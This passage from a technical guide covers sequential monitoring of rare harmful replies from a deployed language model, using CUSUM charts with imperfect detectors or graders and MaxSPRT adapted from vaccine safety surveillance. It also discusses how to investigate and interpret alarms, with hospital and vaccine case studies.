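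With these flagged rates, the information per trial falls from 0.0000386 nats to 0.0000036, so it takes about eleven times as many replies to gather the same evidence. The delay grows by less if the operator keeps the same interval between false alarms. For an interval of 10 million replies, the diffusion approximation gives an average delay of 750,000 replies from a score of zero, about six times the 123,000 for a perfect detector. The score on flags changes more slowly, so it has fewer chances to reach a high level by accident in 10 million replies, and the limit can require less evidence. An operator who required the same evidence as before would wait 1.3 million replies for an alarm and have a false alarm every 87 million.

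### Why false positives matter more than misses

The next table gives the delay for several detectors, again from a score of zero and with 10 million replies between false alarms.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags per 100,000, before and after a doubling | Apparent rise | Average replies to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 and 20 | 100% | 123,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 and 10 | 100% | 211,000 |
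| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 and 19 | 90% | 143,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 19 and 28 | 47% | 223,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 109 and 118 | 8% | 750,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 110 and 120 | 9% | 650,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1,009 and 1,018 | 0.9% | 2.7 million |

A chart detects a doubling of the event rate three times as fast with a detector that misses half of all events but never flags a harmless reply as with one that catches every event but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Misses lower the flag rate, but it still doubles when the event rate doubles. False positives add a constant background of flags, which makes the proportional increase smaller and harder to detect.

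Sensitivity also matters. When false positives dominate, the information per trial is roughly proportional to s²/f, where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, so halving the sensitivity loses more information than doubling the false-positive rate. But the false-positive rate often has more room to improve, since it can often be reduced by a factor of ten or a hundred, while a sensitivity of 90% can rise only to 100%.

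*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that the relative bias of the measured rate is about f/p for rare violations, which is tenfold in the running example. On the platform the paper studied, false positives were mostly content close to the policy line, so a rise in flags can reflect a worse experience for users even when true violations have not increased.

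The operator can often trade sensitivity for fewer false positives by raising the detector's threshold. If a stricter threshold caught only 50% of harmful replies but wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 100,000, the delay would fall from 750,000 replies to about 240,000. A threshold chosen for blocking harmful replies, where misses are serious, may therefore work poorly for the chart.

### Redesigning k and h

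The Bernoulli formulas still apply if the user replaces p0 and p1 with the corresponding flagged rates, q0 and q1, and sets the alarm limit from run lengths at q0. In the running example, this gives k = 882 and h ≈ 39,800 replies for a gap chart of flags. Bourke's tables do not help here because the smallest rise they cover is 50%.

The same conversion applies to the maximum tolerable failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit of α on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (s − f) × α on the flagged rate. A limit of 15 harmful replies per 100,000 becomes a limit of 113.5 flags per 100,000.

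One easy mistake is to feed flags into the chart designed for true events, with k = 7,210 and h = 54,989. Flags arrive every 918 replies on average, so almost every one raises the score, and the chart signals about every 8,500 replies, or twelve times a day at 100,000 replies a day. Another is to measure the flagged baseline correctly but design the chart to detect a doubling of the flagged rate. With a false alarm every 10 million replies, that chart would take about 2.9 million replies to detect a doubling of the true event rate, nearly four times as long as the redesigned one.

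Even the redesigned chart depends on an unusually accurate baseline. Its break-even rate is 113.4 flags per 100,000, only 4% above the baseline of 109. If the user underestimates the flagged baseline by 4%, the score no longer tends to fall when nothing has changed. With true events, the user had to underestimate the baseline by 31% for this to happen. Estimating the flagged rate to within 1% takes about 10,000 flags, or 9 million replies.

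### Correcting the estimate does not restore the information

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for language models used as graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the running example, the denominator is large enough at 0.899, but the estimate is still imprecise because the numerator is a small difference between two large counts, 109 minus 100. A day with 100,000 replies gives an estimate of 10 events per 100,000, with a standard error of nearly 12.

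The estimator can also fail outright. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a grader in a live service that missed most true cases, with a sensitivity of about 20%. It flagged nothing in one dataset, so no formula could recover the true rate there.

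Chen and Yang (2022), in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, apply the correction to every flag and then chart an EWMA of the results. In simulations with baselines from 5% to 50%, they found that the corrected chart detected rises about as fast as a chart of the true outcomes, and faster than an uncorrected chart of the flags. The correction itself cannot make detection faster, because the corrected average is a linear function of the uncorrected one, and so two charts with the same flags and the same false-alarm rate must signal at the same time. Yet in one design with a 5% baseline, the limit was 2.363 standard deviations for the uncorrected chart and 1.645 for the corrected one. On the same flags, the lower limit would speed up detection only by allowing more false alarms.

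A better way to recover information is to keep the detector's score instead of reducing it to a flag. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) runs a CUSUM on the estimated probability, A, that each trial is an event. For a doubling of the event rate from 10 per 100,000, each reply's likelihood ratio is close to 1 + A. A reply that is 95% likely to be harmful multiplies the evidence by 1.95, and one that is 8% likely to be harmful multiplies it by 1.08, about the same as an ordinary flag in the running example.

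Suppose that among the 109 flags per 100,000 replies, 10 have high scores and include 8 of the 9 real events. Using the scores would then provide about seven times as much information per reply as counting all flags equally. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. It also assumes that the detector scores harmful replies the same way before and after the change, and that the same is true of harmless replies. Evans and G'Sell give the example of a dengue fever outbreak, which makes the disease more common but doesn't change its symptoms.

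### Inspection errors in charts for rare defects

Manufacturers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error*, Chen, Chang and Chen trace the early work to Case, who studied p-charts in 1980, and Suich, who studied charts of defect counts in 1988. In 2000, Lu and colleagues adjusted the limits of gap charts for inspection errors.

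Sharma (2003), in *A Study of Properties and Applications of Control Charts*, examined those limits at rates close to the running example's. In the main design, 5 items per 100,000 are defective, and inspectors miss 20% of defects and wrongly reject 1 good item in 10,000. The flagged rate is therefore 14 per 100,000. The chart signals when a gap is very short or very long.

| True defects per 100,000 | Flagged per 100,000 | Average flags to a signal | Average items to a signal |
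|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (baseline) | 14 | 1,213 | 8.7 million |
| 10 | 18 | 2,023 | 11.2 million |
| 20 | 26 | 1,572 | 6.0 million |
| 50 | 50 | 818 | 1.6 million |

The first and third columns are Sharma's, and the others are calculated from the misclassification formula. When the defect rate doubles, the chart takes longer to signal than it does at the baseline rate, because more than half of its false alarms come from very long gaps, which become rarer as defects rise. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003) describes the same flaw and proposes limits that make the run length longest at the baseline. With Sharma's version of those limits, an 80% rise in defects shortened the average run from 1,862 flags to 1,641, which is still far too slow to be useful.

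This is mostly because the gap chart evaluates each gap separately. By the diffusion approximation, a CUSUM designed for a rise from 14 to 18 flags per 100,000, with the same 8.7 million items between false alarms, would detect the doubling in about 550,000 items.

Sharma also found that false positives affected the run length much more than misses did. In a design where inspectors missed half of all defects, raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 6 per 100,000 lengthened the in-control run from 262 flags to 665. Then reducing misses to 20% lengthened it only to 800.

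Fewer studies cover CUSUMs with inspection errors. In *The Effect of Misclassification Due to Measurement Error on CUSUM Control Charts*, Chakraborty and Khurshid derived run lengths for a specialised case, counts that follow a Poisson distribution modified to allow for an intervention. The running example's figures therefore come from applying the general Bernoulli theory to flags, not from a published study of a Bernoulli CUSUM with inspection errors.

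### When the detector itself changes

So far we have assumed that s and f are constant. If f rises from 100 to 109 per 100,000, the flagged rate rises from 109 to 118, as it would if harmful replies had doubled. If f falls from 100 to 91 while harmful replies double, the flagged rate stays at 109 and the chart doesn't detect the doubling. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 45% would also hide a doubling.

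A new version of the detector can easily change f by 9%, and so can a change in traffic. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies about medication doses and 0.09% of other harmless replies. If replies about doses grow from 1% to 2% of traffic, f rises by 9 per 100,000, or about 9%. If the operator knows the false-positive rate for each topic, the chart can allow for this by measuring the gaps between flags by the number of flags expected, as it does for daily cycles.

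Language-model graders vary much more than this. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), one grader's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt that produced the replies. These estimates come from small samples, but they make it unsafe to use one pooled error rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a grader's error rates on one AI agent cannot in general be applied to another, because the errors can depend on what the agent did. A new model version could therefore change the detector's error rates even if the detector stays the same.

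In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues tried to detect a rise in a model's errors without labelling new data. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and used old labelled data to choose a threshold at which fewer than 20% of its flags were mistaken. On new data, they tracked the share of cases above the threshold with a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often the user checks it. On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years, it detected 48%, with 2% false alarms.

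Their guarantee against false alarms requires that mistaken flags do not become more common as a share of all cases. In their tests, this held only about half the time. They consider the violations minor because the excess was often below 0.01. That is reasonable for errors that affect a large share of cases, but 0.01 is 1,000 per 100,000, a hundred times the running example's baseline. For rare events, the method would need a far stricter version of the assumption. Without labels, an operator cannot tell a change in the detector from a change in the event rate.

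### Reviewing flagged trials

The most effective remedy is to have people check each flag and chart only the confirmed events. Sharma expects factories to do this routinely, since someone will probably re-examine a rejected item. The next table shows the effect at 100,000 replies a day if the reviewers make no mistakes. The false-alarm interval is again 10 million replies.

| What the chart counts | Reviews per day at baseline | Average replies to detect a doubling |
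|---|---|---|
| All flags, unreviewed | 0 | 750,000 |
| Confirmed events from a random tenth of flags | 11 | 720,000 |
| Confirmed events from a random half of flags | 55 | 230,000 |
| Confirmed events from all flags | 109 | 134,000 |
| Confirmed events from all replies | 100,000 | 123,000 |

Reviewing all 109 daily flags lets the chart detect a rise in the event rate almost as quickly as reviewing all 100,000 replies would. At three minutes per flag, this would take about five and a half hours a day. Reviewing a tenth of the flags gives about the same detection speed as charting all of them unreviewed, and it prevents a rise in false positives from raising the confirmed rate.

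The reviewers need not be perfect. If they confirm every real event but also 1% of the mistaken flags, the delay rises from 134,000 replies to 143,000. The time they take to review flags also adds to the delay.

A second automatic detector is cheaper than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *An np-control chart for inspection errors and repeated classifications* (2011) finds that classifying items repeatedly reduces the effect of errors. If errors were independent, requiring two flags would cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and sensitivity only from 90% to 81%, but errors from two runs of the same language model on the same borderline reply are unlikely to be independent.

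### Auditing unflagged trials

Reviewing flagged replies does not show how many harmful replies the detector misses. At the baseline, it misses 1 harmful reply per 100,000 replies, so an auditor who read 1,000 random unflagged replies a day would find one about every 100 days. Even if 30,000 audited replies contained no harm, the 95% upper bound on misses would be 10 per 100,000 replies. With 9 correct flags per 100,000 replies, the true sensitivity could then be as low as 47%.

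The operator can find more misses by sampling more heavily from replies that score just below the threshold. Weighting each event found by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased. However, a single event from a lightly sampled group can dominate the result, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends checking for this with an effective sample size. The operator can also estimate sensitivity by running the detector on known harmful replies. With 400 of them, the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is 1.5 percentage points, although test examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

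Some methods use the flags on all trials to reduce the uncertainty of a rate estimated from a random audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers one such estimator. In the running example, it would reduce the variance by only about 7%, because so few flags are real events. Flags are more useful for choosing which replies to review.

### Re-estimating the error rates

An operator who charts unreviewed flags must keep checking the false positive rate f. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends using labelled data from the same period as the measurements. To notice a 9% change in f, the operator would want a standard error of about 3%, which takes roughly 1,100 false positives from 1.1 million replies. Finding that many means reviewing about 1,200 flags, and an operator who reviews them could chart the confirmed events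 instead.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes labelling events and harmless trials in the ratio that gives the narrowest interval. For the running example, the best ratio is about a thousand harmless replies to each harmful one, because an error in f affects nearly every trial, while an error in s affects only the events.

A planned change of detector is easier to handle. The operator can run the new version on stored replies from the baseline period and calculate a new q0, which for 9 million replies takes computing time but avoids a three-month wait. The chart then restarts with new constants. To catch unplanned changes, such as a supplier updating the grader without notice, the operator can run the detector every day on a fixed set of stored replies. Because the text stays the same, any shift in the flags beyond the grader's usual run-to-run variation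 must come from the detector. This check cannot detect a change in the traffic, which requires a review of current flags.

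## Using the maximized sequential probability ratio test, as in vaccine safety

If a vaccine causes harm, it does so from the first dose, so there is no need to search for when the adverse event rate rose. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), the standard tool for monitoring new vaccines in the United States, is the generalized likelihood ratio chart with its starting point fixed at the launch. It would also suit a new version of a language model, because any harm the new version causes would begin at its launch.

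### Wald's test and its fixed alternative

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The user names two hypotheses, that events occur at the baseline rate or at r times that rate, and updates the log-likelihood ratio as data arrive. For rare events it is

c ln r − (r − 1)m,

where c now stands for the number of events observed since the launch and m for the number expected at the baseline rate. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, describe how the test compares this ratio with an upper and a lower limit. Reaching the upper limit, about ln((1 − β)/α), counts as evidence of harm. Reaching the lower one, about ln(β/(1 − α)), ends the test in favour of the baseline. Here α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of missing a rise to r. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits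 are 2.89 and −2.25. Page's CUSUM amounts to running Wald's test with a lower limit of zero and starting again each time the score gets there.

Choosing r is difficult for a new vaccine. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, warn that a poor choice can delay a signal or prevent it. Suppose the user picks r = 10. Each observed event then adds 2.30 to the score and each expected event subtracts 9, so the score tends to fall unless the true risk is at least 3.9 times the baseline. If the vaccine triples the risk, the test will usually end by accepting it as safe. A CUSUM designed for the same r would be slow to signal, but it would keep monitoring.

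### Maximizing over the size of the risk

MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues set out in full in 2011, replaces the guess with whatever r fits the data best. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood ratio, c/r − m, to zero gives r = c/m. Substituting this back gives the statistic

c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

when c exceeds m. Otherwise the statistic is zero, because the test looks only for increases. There is no lower limit. The test signals if the statistic reaches a critical value, and ends without a signal once m reaches a preset total, T.

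Suppose an operator launches a new model version and tests its first 200,000 replies against the baseline of 10 harmful replies per 100,000, so T is 20 expected events. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a critical value of 3.628 for a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test. Solving the formula for m shows how early each event must occur to trigger the signal.

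| Harmful replies so far | Signal if they occur within | Observed rate at that point, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 replies | 101 times |
| 2 | 1,278 replies | 15.6 times |
| 3 | 3,729 replies | 8.0 times |
| 5 | 11,120 replies | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 37,090 replies | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 102,400 replies | 1.95 times |

If six of the first 20,000 replies are harmful and the operator expected two, the statistic is 6 ln 3 − 4, or 2.59. A seventh harmful reply at reply 21,000 raises it to 3.53, and an eighth at reply 22,000 raises it to 4.53, which is high enough to signal.

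As the last column shows, a signal at the fifth event always comes with an estimated risk of at least 4.5 times the baseline, whatever the true risk, because the test would not have signaled at a smaller ratio. Estimates taken at an early signal therefore tend to be too high.

A test that ends without a signal may also have missed a real increase. By Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, this test detects a doubling of the rate 92% of the time but a 50% rise only 45% of the time. Extending it to a million replies, with T = 100 and a critical value of 3.952, raises the chance of detecting a 50% rise to 98%. They argue that extending surveillance is cheap once the system exists, whereas every extra patient in a clinical trial costs money.

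### Computing the critical values exactly

The calculation relies on the fact that a signal can happen only at an event. Any trial critical value sets a deadline for each count, like those in the table, and the program works through the deadlines in order, carrying forward the probability of every count that has not yet caused a signal. For the value 3.628, at the baseline rate:

1. The chance of an event in the first 99 replies is 0.98%.
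2. The chance that the test survives this but signals at the second event, by reply 1,278, is 0.64%.
3. The chance that it survives both and signals at the third event, by reply 3,729, is 0.45%.

Adding up these chances through 200,000 replies gives the total false-alarm probability. If the total is not 5%, the program adjusts the critical value and repeats the calculation. Kulldorff and Silva report that three to seven rounds give eight decimal places of precision. The free R package *Sequential* does this for Poisson and binomial data. *Package {Sequential}* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2026) documents the September 2026 release.

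### Requiring a minimum number of events

In the calculation above, alarms based on three events or fewer use up 2.1 of the 5 percentage points. Few investigators would act on one or two cases anyway. In an analysis of low platelet counts after a meningococcal vaccine, Lieu and colleagues had observed one case by week 12, which gave a statistic of 1.58. A second case that week would have raised it to 4.45, above the critical value of 2.86.

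Kulldorff and Silva calculated what happens if the test cannot signal before a minimum number of events, M. This rules out the earliest false alarms, so the critical value can be lower for the same 5% false alarm probability. With M = 4 it drops from 3.628 to 3.176, and the operator in the example gets a signal at the seventh harmful reply instead of the eighth. The next table converts their results for T = 20 into replies. The averages include only the tests that signal.

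| Minimum events | Chance of detecting a doubling | Average replies to detect a doubling | Average replies to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 69,600 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 66,200 | 3,300 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 65,700 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 69,600 | 10,000 |

When the adverse event rate doubles, requiring at least three or six events before a signal raises the chance of detection and shortens the delay. A tenfold rise takes longer to detect with these minimums, though only slightly longer with a minimum of three. The recommended minimum is four (M = 4). The analyst still has to monitor from the first dose, since four events could occur at once.

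### Looking weekly instead of continuously

Health records arrive in batches, so most programmes test weekly or monthly. Fewer tests mean fewer chances of a false alarm. If the operator in the example tested only after 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000 replies but kept the limit of 3.628, the total false-alarm probability would be about 1% instead of 5%. A lower limit, calculated for those four tests, would restore the 5% and increase the chance of detecting a given rise.

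However, a tenfold rise that continuous testing would catch after 2,800 replies on average cannot be detected until the first look at 50,000. *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* concludes that a surveillance system should try to obtain data as often as possible. Kulldorff and Silva similarly see no reason to postpone the first look on purpose, and they provide separate critical values for users whose data start late.

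### Concurrent controls and the binomial version

Everything so far treats the expected count as known. The binomial version avoids this by comparing vaccinated people with controls observed over the same period. If there are z units of control time for each unit of vaccinated time, and the vaccine is harmless, each event falls in the vaccinated group with probability p = 1/(1 + z). With c of n events in the vaccinated group, the statistic is

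c ln(c/(np)) + (n − c) ln((n − c)/(n(1 − p)))

when c exceeds np, and zero otherwise.

Lieu and colleagues used the maximized sequential probability ratio test to look for facial paralysis after the meningococcal vaccine, comparing vaccinated and control groups of equal size. The first two cases were both in the vaccinated group, giving a statistic of 1.39, and a third raised it to 2.08. Then a case occurred among the controls and the statistic fell to 0.52. If the first five cases had all been in the vaccinated group, the statistic would have reached 3.47, above the critical value of 2.89. By week 106 there were five cases in the vaccinated group and six among the controls.

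Some studies use people as their own controls, comparing, for example, the first 28 days after vaccination with the following 56. A language-model operator could split traffic at random between the old version and the new one, so that a change in users would affect both. An even split provides less information than a known baseline. If the rate of harmful replies doubles, the split yields about 0.17 nats for every harmful reply expected from the new version at the baseline rate, compared with 0.39 when the baseline is known exactly.

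### An uncertain baseline and the conditional version

Most vaccine studies take their expected counts from past records, which also contain chance variation. Li and Kulldorff (2010), in *A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance*, point out that this biases the ordinary test when the historical sample is small. Their conditional version allows for randomness in both the historical and surveillance periods. Its statistic has the same form as the binomial statistic, with past events in place of the controls.

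The difference can be large. Suppose the baseline of 10 per 100,000 comes from only 20 harmful replies in 200,000. For the eight events in 22,000 replies above, the conditional statistic is 3.83 instead of 4.53. For 34 events in 200,000 replies, it is 1.84 instead of 4.04, because the new sample is now as large as the baseline sample and uncertainty in the baseline matters much more. The conditional test needs its own critical values, and *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (Silva, Li and Kulldorff, 2019) derives exact ones.

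Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, prefer the conditional version when the historical group is less than five times as large as the planned surveillance group. Using the simpler version for a test of 200,000 replies would therefore require a baseline sample of at least a million replies, containing about 100 events.

### What the Vaccine Safety Datalink found

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans, pioneered this kind of monitoring. Lieu and colleagues first tried MaxSPRT on old data about RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that turned out to cause a rare bowel obstruction. With T set at 5 expected cases, the statistic would have crossed its critical value in May 1999, after 16 weeks. According to *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion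 article from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, in July 1999 the CDC published 15 reported cases and recommended postponing further doses, and the vaccine was later withdrawn. The test would have signalled early enough to help, though Lieu and colleagues note that doctors' reports were already drawing attention by May.

Live monitoring later found more seizures in young children after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, count this as an early success because it led to the chickenpox vaccine being given separately.

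Another success they count is the absence of a link between the meningococcal vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis. The first two years of data were weak evidence for this. Lieu and colleagues had no cases after about 120,000 doses, but would have expected only 0.19 at their baseline rate. Even if the vaccine had raised the risk fivefold, they would have had a 38% chance of seeing no cases.

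Other signals faded. Early monitoring of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, but Gandhi and colleagues report that the elevation did not last as surveillance continued. Such a signal could still reflect a small real risk, since the stopping rule exaggerates early estimates. Gandhi and colleagues also mention that the first people to get a new vaccine tend to be at higher risk.

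A drifting baseline can distort the test's results more than chance does. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that in pilot work with Wald's test, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led the team to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed greatly over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

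The 5% limit covers only errors from repeated testing. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* finds that systematic error, such as a comparison group that differs from the vaccinated one, raises the false alarm rate above the intended level. Correcting for how far a vaccine's estimated effects on unrelated outcomes usually deviate from no effect brought the rate back to roughly that level. An operator who sets α at 5% and uses last year's traffic as the baseline should expect a similar problem.

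### COVID-19 vaccines and current practice

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied the test retrospectively to the Korean campaign, month by month, using records of over 43 million people. They took expected counts from 2018 and 2019 and scaled them down to allow for insurance claims that would not yet have arrived. The test signalled for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in April 2021 and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that September, both before the Korean regulator acted. It gave no signal for heart attacks or for an intestinal condition included as a negative control. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish real risks from unrelated illness, at least for fairly strong effects in a very large population.

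*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* states that individual case reports from Israel and the United States raised the concern about myocarditis, and that analyses of large databases followed. The concern therefore did not first come from real-time monitoring with MaxSPRT.

Gandhi and colleagues reviewed 18 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024 that monitored vaccines in near real time. About 61% used some version of MaxSPRT, 56% tested weekly and 78% used historical comparison rates. Only a third followed up their signals with a more rigorous study. Delays in records still slow monitoring, and some Vaccine Safety Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for the records to fill in. According to the National Academies, monitoring events rarer than 1 in 100,000 requires more data than the Datalink has.

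Later corrections to the records can also undo a signal. Silva and Maro give an example in which all four events fall in the risk period after vaccination, when only a third would be expected there by chance. The probability of this is 1.2%, low enough for a signal. If a later check moves one event to the control period, the probability of at least three is 11%, and the test should not have signaled. Some analysts freeze the data at each look, and others restart the test as if they had never tested. Silva and Maro instead ask the user to set the largest number of corrections to expect, then choose limits that keep both the false-alarm probability and the chance of detection on target. This method would also help an operator whose reviewers sometimes reverse a judgment that a reply was harmful.

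US policy has become less favourable to this work. In May 2026, CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had blocked publication of several studies supporting the safety of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines. In October, the health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. The CIDRAP opinion article objects that such reports usually cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many vaccinated people they come from.

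### Total false-alarm probability and late rises

MaxSPRT limits the probability of any false alarm during a test of fixed length. A CUSUM has no planned end, so its designer sets an ARL instead. A fair comparison is between a MaxSPRT lasting a million replies, with T = 100, and Bourke's CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the event rate, started at zero and with an average of 2,000 events between false alarms. Each has close to a 5% chance of a false alarm within the million replies.

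If the rate has doubled from the outset, MaxSPRT detects the increase faster than the CUSUM. Kulldorff and Silva's average delay corresponds to 93,000 replies, compared with about 140,000 for the CUSUM. The running example's CUSUM with its head start takes 68,000, but has about a 15% chance of a false alarm within a million replies.

The result reverses when the rate rises later. In the next table, harmful replies are assumed to be evenly spaced, with one every 10,000 replies before the rate doubles and one every 5,000 after.

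| Replies before the doubling | Further replies until MaxSPRT signals | Further replies until the CUSUM signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105,000 | 145,000 |
| 200,000 | 190,000 | 145,000 |
| 500,000 | 260,000 | 145,000 |
| 700,000 | 295,000 | 145,000 |
| 800,000 | no signal before the test ends | 145,000 |

MaxSPRT compares the observed and expected totals since launch, so a long normal period dilutes a later excess. In the last row, the total reaches 120 harmful replies by the end of the test, short of the 130 needed for a signal. The CUSUM's score is at zero when the rise begins, however long the chart has been running.

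MaxSPRT is even slower after a lucky start. If only 40 harmful replies occur in the first 500,000 instead of 50, it takes 380,000 replies to detect the later doubling. The CUSUM's delay stays at 145,000 because Page's floor at zero removes the "credit" from the early replies.

Restarting MaxSPRT would clear the accumulated credit, and an operator might naturally do this with each new model version. But each restarted test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. With 12 versions a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With back-to-back tests of 200,000 replies, false alarms would occur about once every four million replies.

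## Responding to an alarm

A CUSUM alarm is evidence that the event rate has risen, but it doesn't identify the cause. Some organisations have rules for responding. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced a CUSUM of stillbirths and newborn deaths at full term, called MOSS, for every maternity unit in England. After a signal, senior staff have eight working days to check the safety of the labour ward. If the signal is red, the higher of two levels, NHS England also requires someone from outside the hospital trust to review the check.

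### Checking the record

The first step is to check the data (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007, *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*). Data errors are common and usually quicker to find than failures of care. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed up 154 CUSUM mortality alerts that the regulator had asked English hospitals to investigate. The hospitals reported coding problems in 50% of cases and care they could improve in 69%. In 13%, they found nothing to improve or only an unusual mix of patients.

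The 69% is hard to interpret, because a typical review covered 24 patients' notes, and reading that many closely might turn up something at any hospital. There was no comparison with hospitals that had received no alert. In 25% of cases the hospital thought failings might have affected what happened to patients, which is closer to what an alert is supposed to detect.

An alarm in the running example is typically based on 20 to 30 harmful replies, so a reviewer can reread them all in an afternoon. Duplicates, a single persistent user or a change in how reviewers apply the definition may explain the alarm. The count of harmless replies also needs checking, because if a logging fault drops half of them, the gaps between harmful replies halve and the chart responds as if the event rate had doubled.

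The next step is to compare the mix of trials before and after the apparent rise. NHS England's *Annex 5*, a Q&A about MOSS, warns that units with neonatal intensive care and heart surgery may signal more often because they care for more babies with serious congenital conditions. A drifting detector or a baseline set too low can also cause an alarm when the true rate has not changed.

### When the rise began and how large it is

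The usual estimate of when the rise began is the last time the score was zero, because that starting point gives the strongest evidence of a rise. In the earlier example with ten harmful replies, the score was last at zero just after the first of them, 8,000 replies before the alarm. With a head start, the score for the same record never reached zero, so this method gives no estimate.

The last zero can come well after a small rise begins, because the score may return to zero several times before it climbs to the limit. After a 50% rise, the running example's chart takes about 350,000 replies to signal. By the diffusion approximation, the last zero comes only about 153,000 replies before the alarm. At 100,000 replies a day, that is about two days after the rise began. Investigators should therefore also look at changes made some time before the last zero.

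To estimate the size of the rise, one can divide the events since the last zero by the trials since then. In the example this gives 112 per 100,000. Such estimates tend to be too high because the chart signals only when events have come unusually close together. If N events have occurred since the last zero, the score can reach h only if they fell within N × k − h replies. The estimated rate at the alarm is therefore at least

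N / (N × k − h).

With the running example's constants, this is 58 per 100,000 for ten events, 22 for twenty and 16 for fifty. It never falls below 13.9, even if the true rate is still 10.

The next table gives diffusion approximations for the data recorded since the CUSUM was last at zero. The estimated rate is the average number of events divided by the average number of replies.

| True rate, per 100,000 | Average events since the last zero | Average replies since the last zero | Estimated rate, per 100,000 |
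|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (false alarm) | 25 | 123,000 | 20 |
| 15 | 29 | 153,000 | 19 |
| 20 | 22 | 105,000 | 21 |

The estimate is close to 20 in every row, so it can't distinguish a false alarm from a real doubling.

### What later data show

The remedy is to estimate the rate again from trials after the alarm, because those trials did not contribute to it. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, tracked deaths before and after 172 of the English alerts. In the three months up to an alert, the hospital averaged 3.77 deaths a month in the relevant patient group, 89% more than expected. In the next three months it averaged 2.49, 29% more than expected.

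The alert letters can't explain much of that fall, since hospitals received them about three months after the chart signalled. Cecil and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, though some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted before the letter arrived. Either way, the 29% is a better guide than the 89% to the excess that remained.

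Sibanda and Sibanda's maternity study shows the same pattern at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. They used the hospital's records to monitor low Apgar scores, defined as scores below 7 out of 10 for a newborn's condition five minutes after birth. The rate of low scores had fallen from 0.86% to 0.44% after the hospital began regular emergency training in 2000, and they wanted a chart to detect a return to the old rate. They took the 0.44% baseline from 2001 to 2004 and ran separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers on the 4,028 eligible deliveries of 2005.

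| Group | Baseline | Deliveries at which the chart signalled | Rate before each alarm | Rate after the last alarm |
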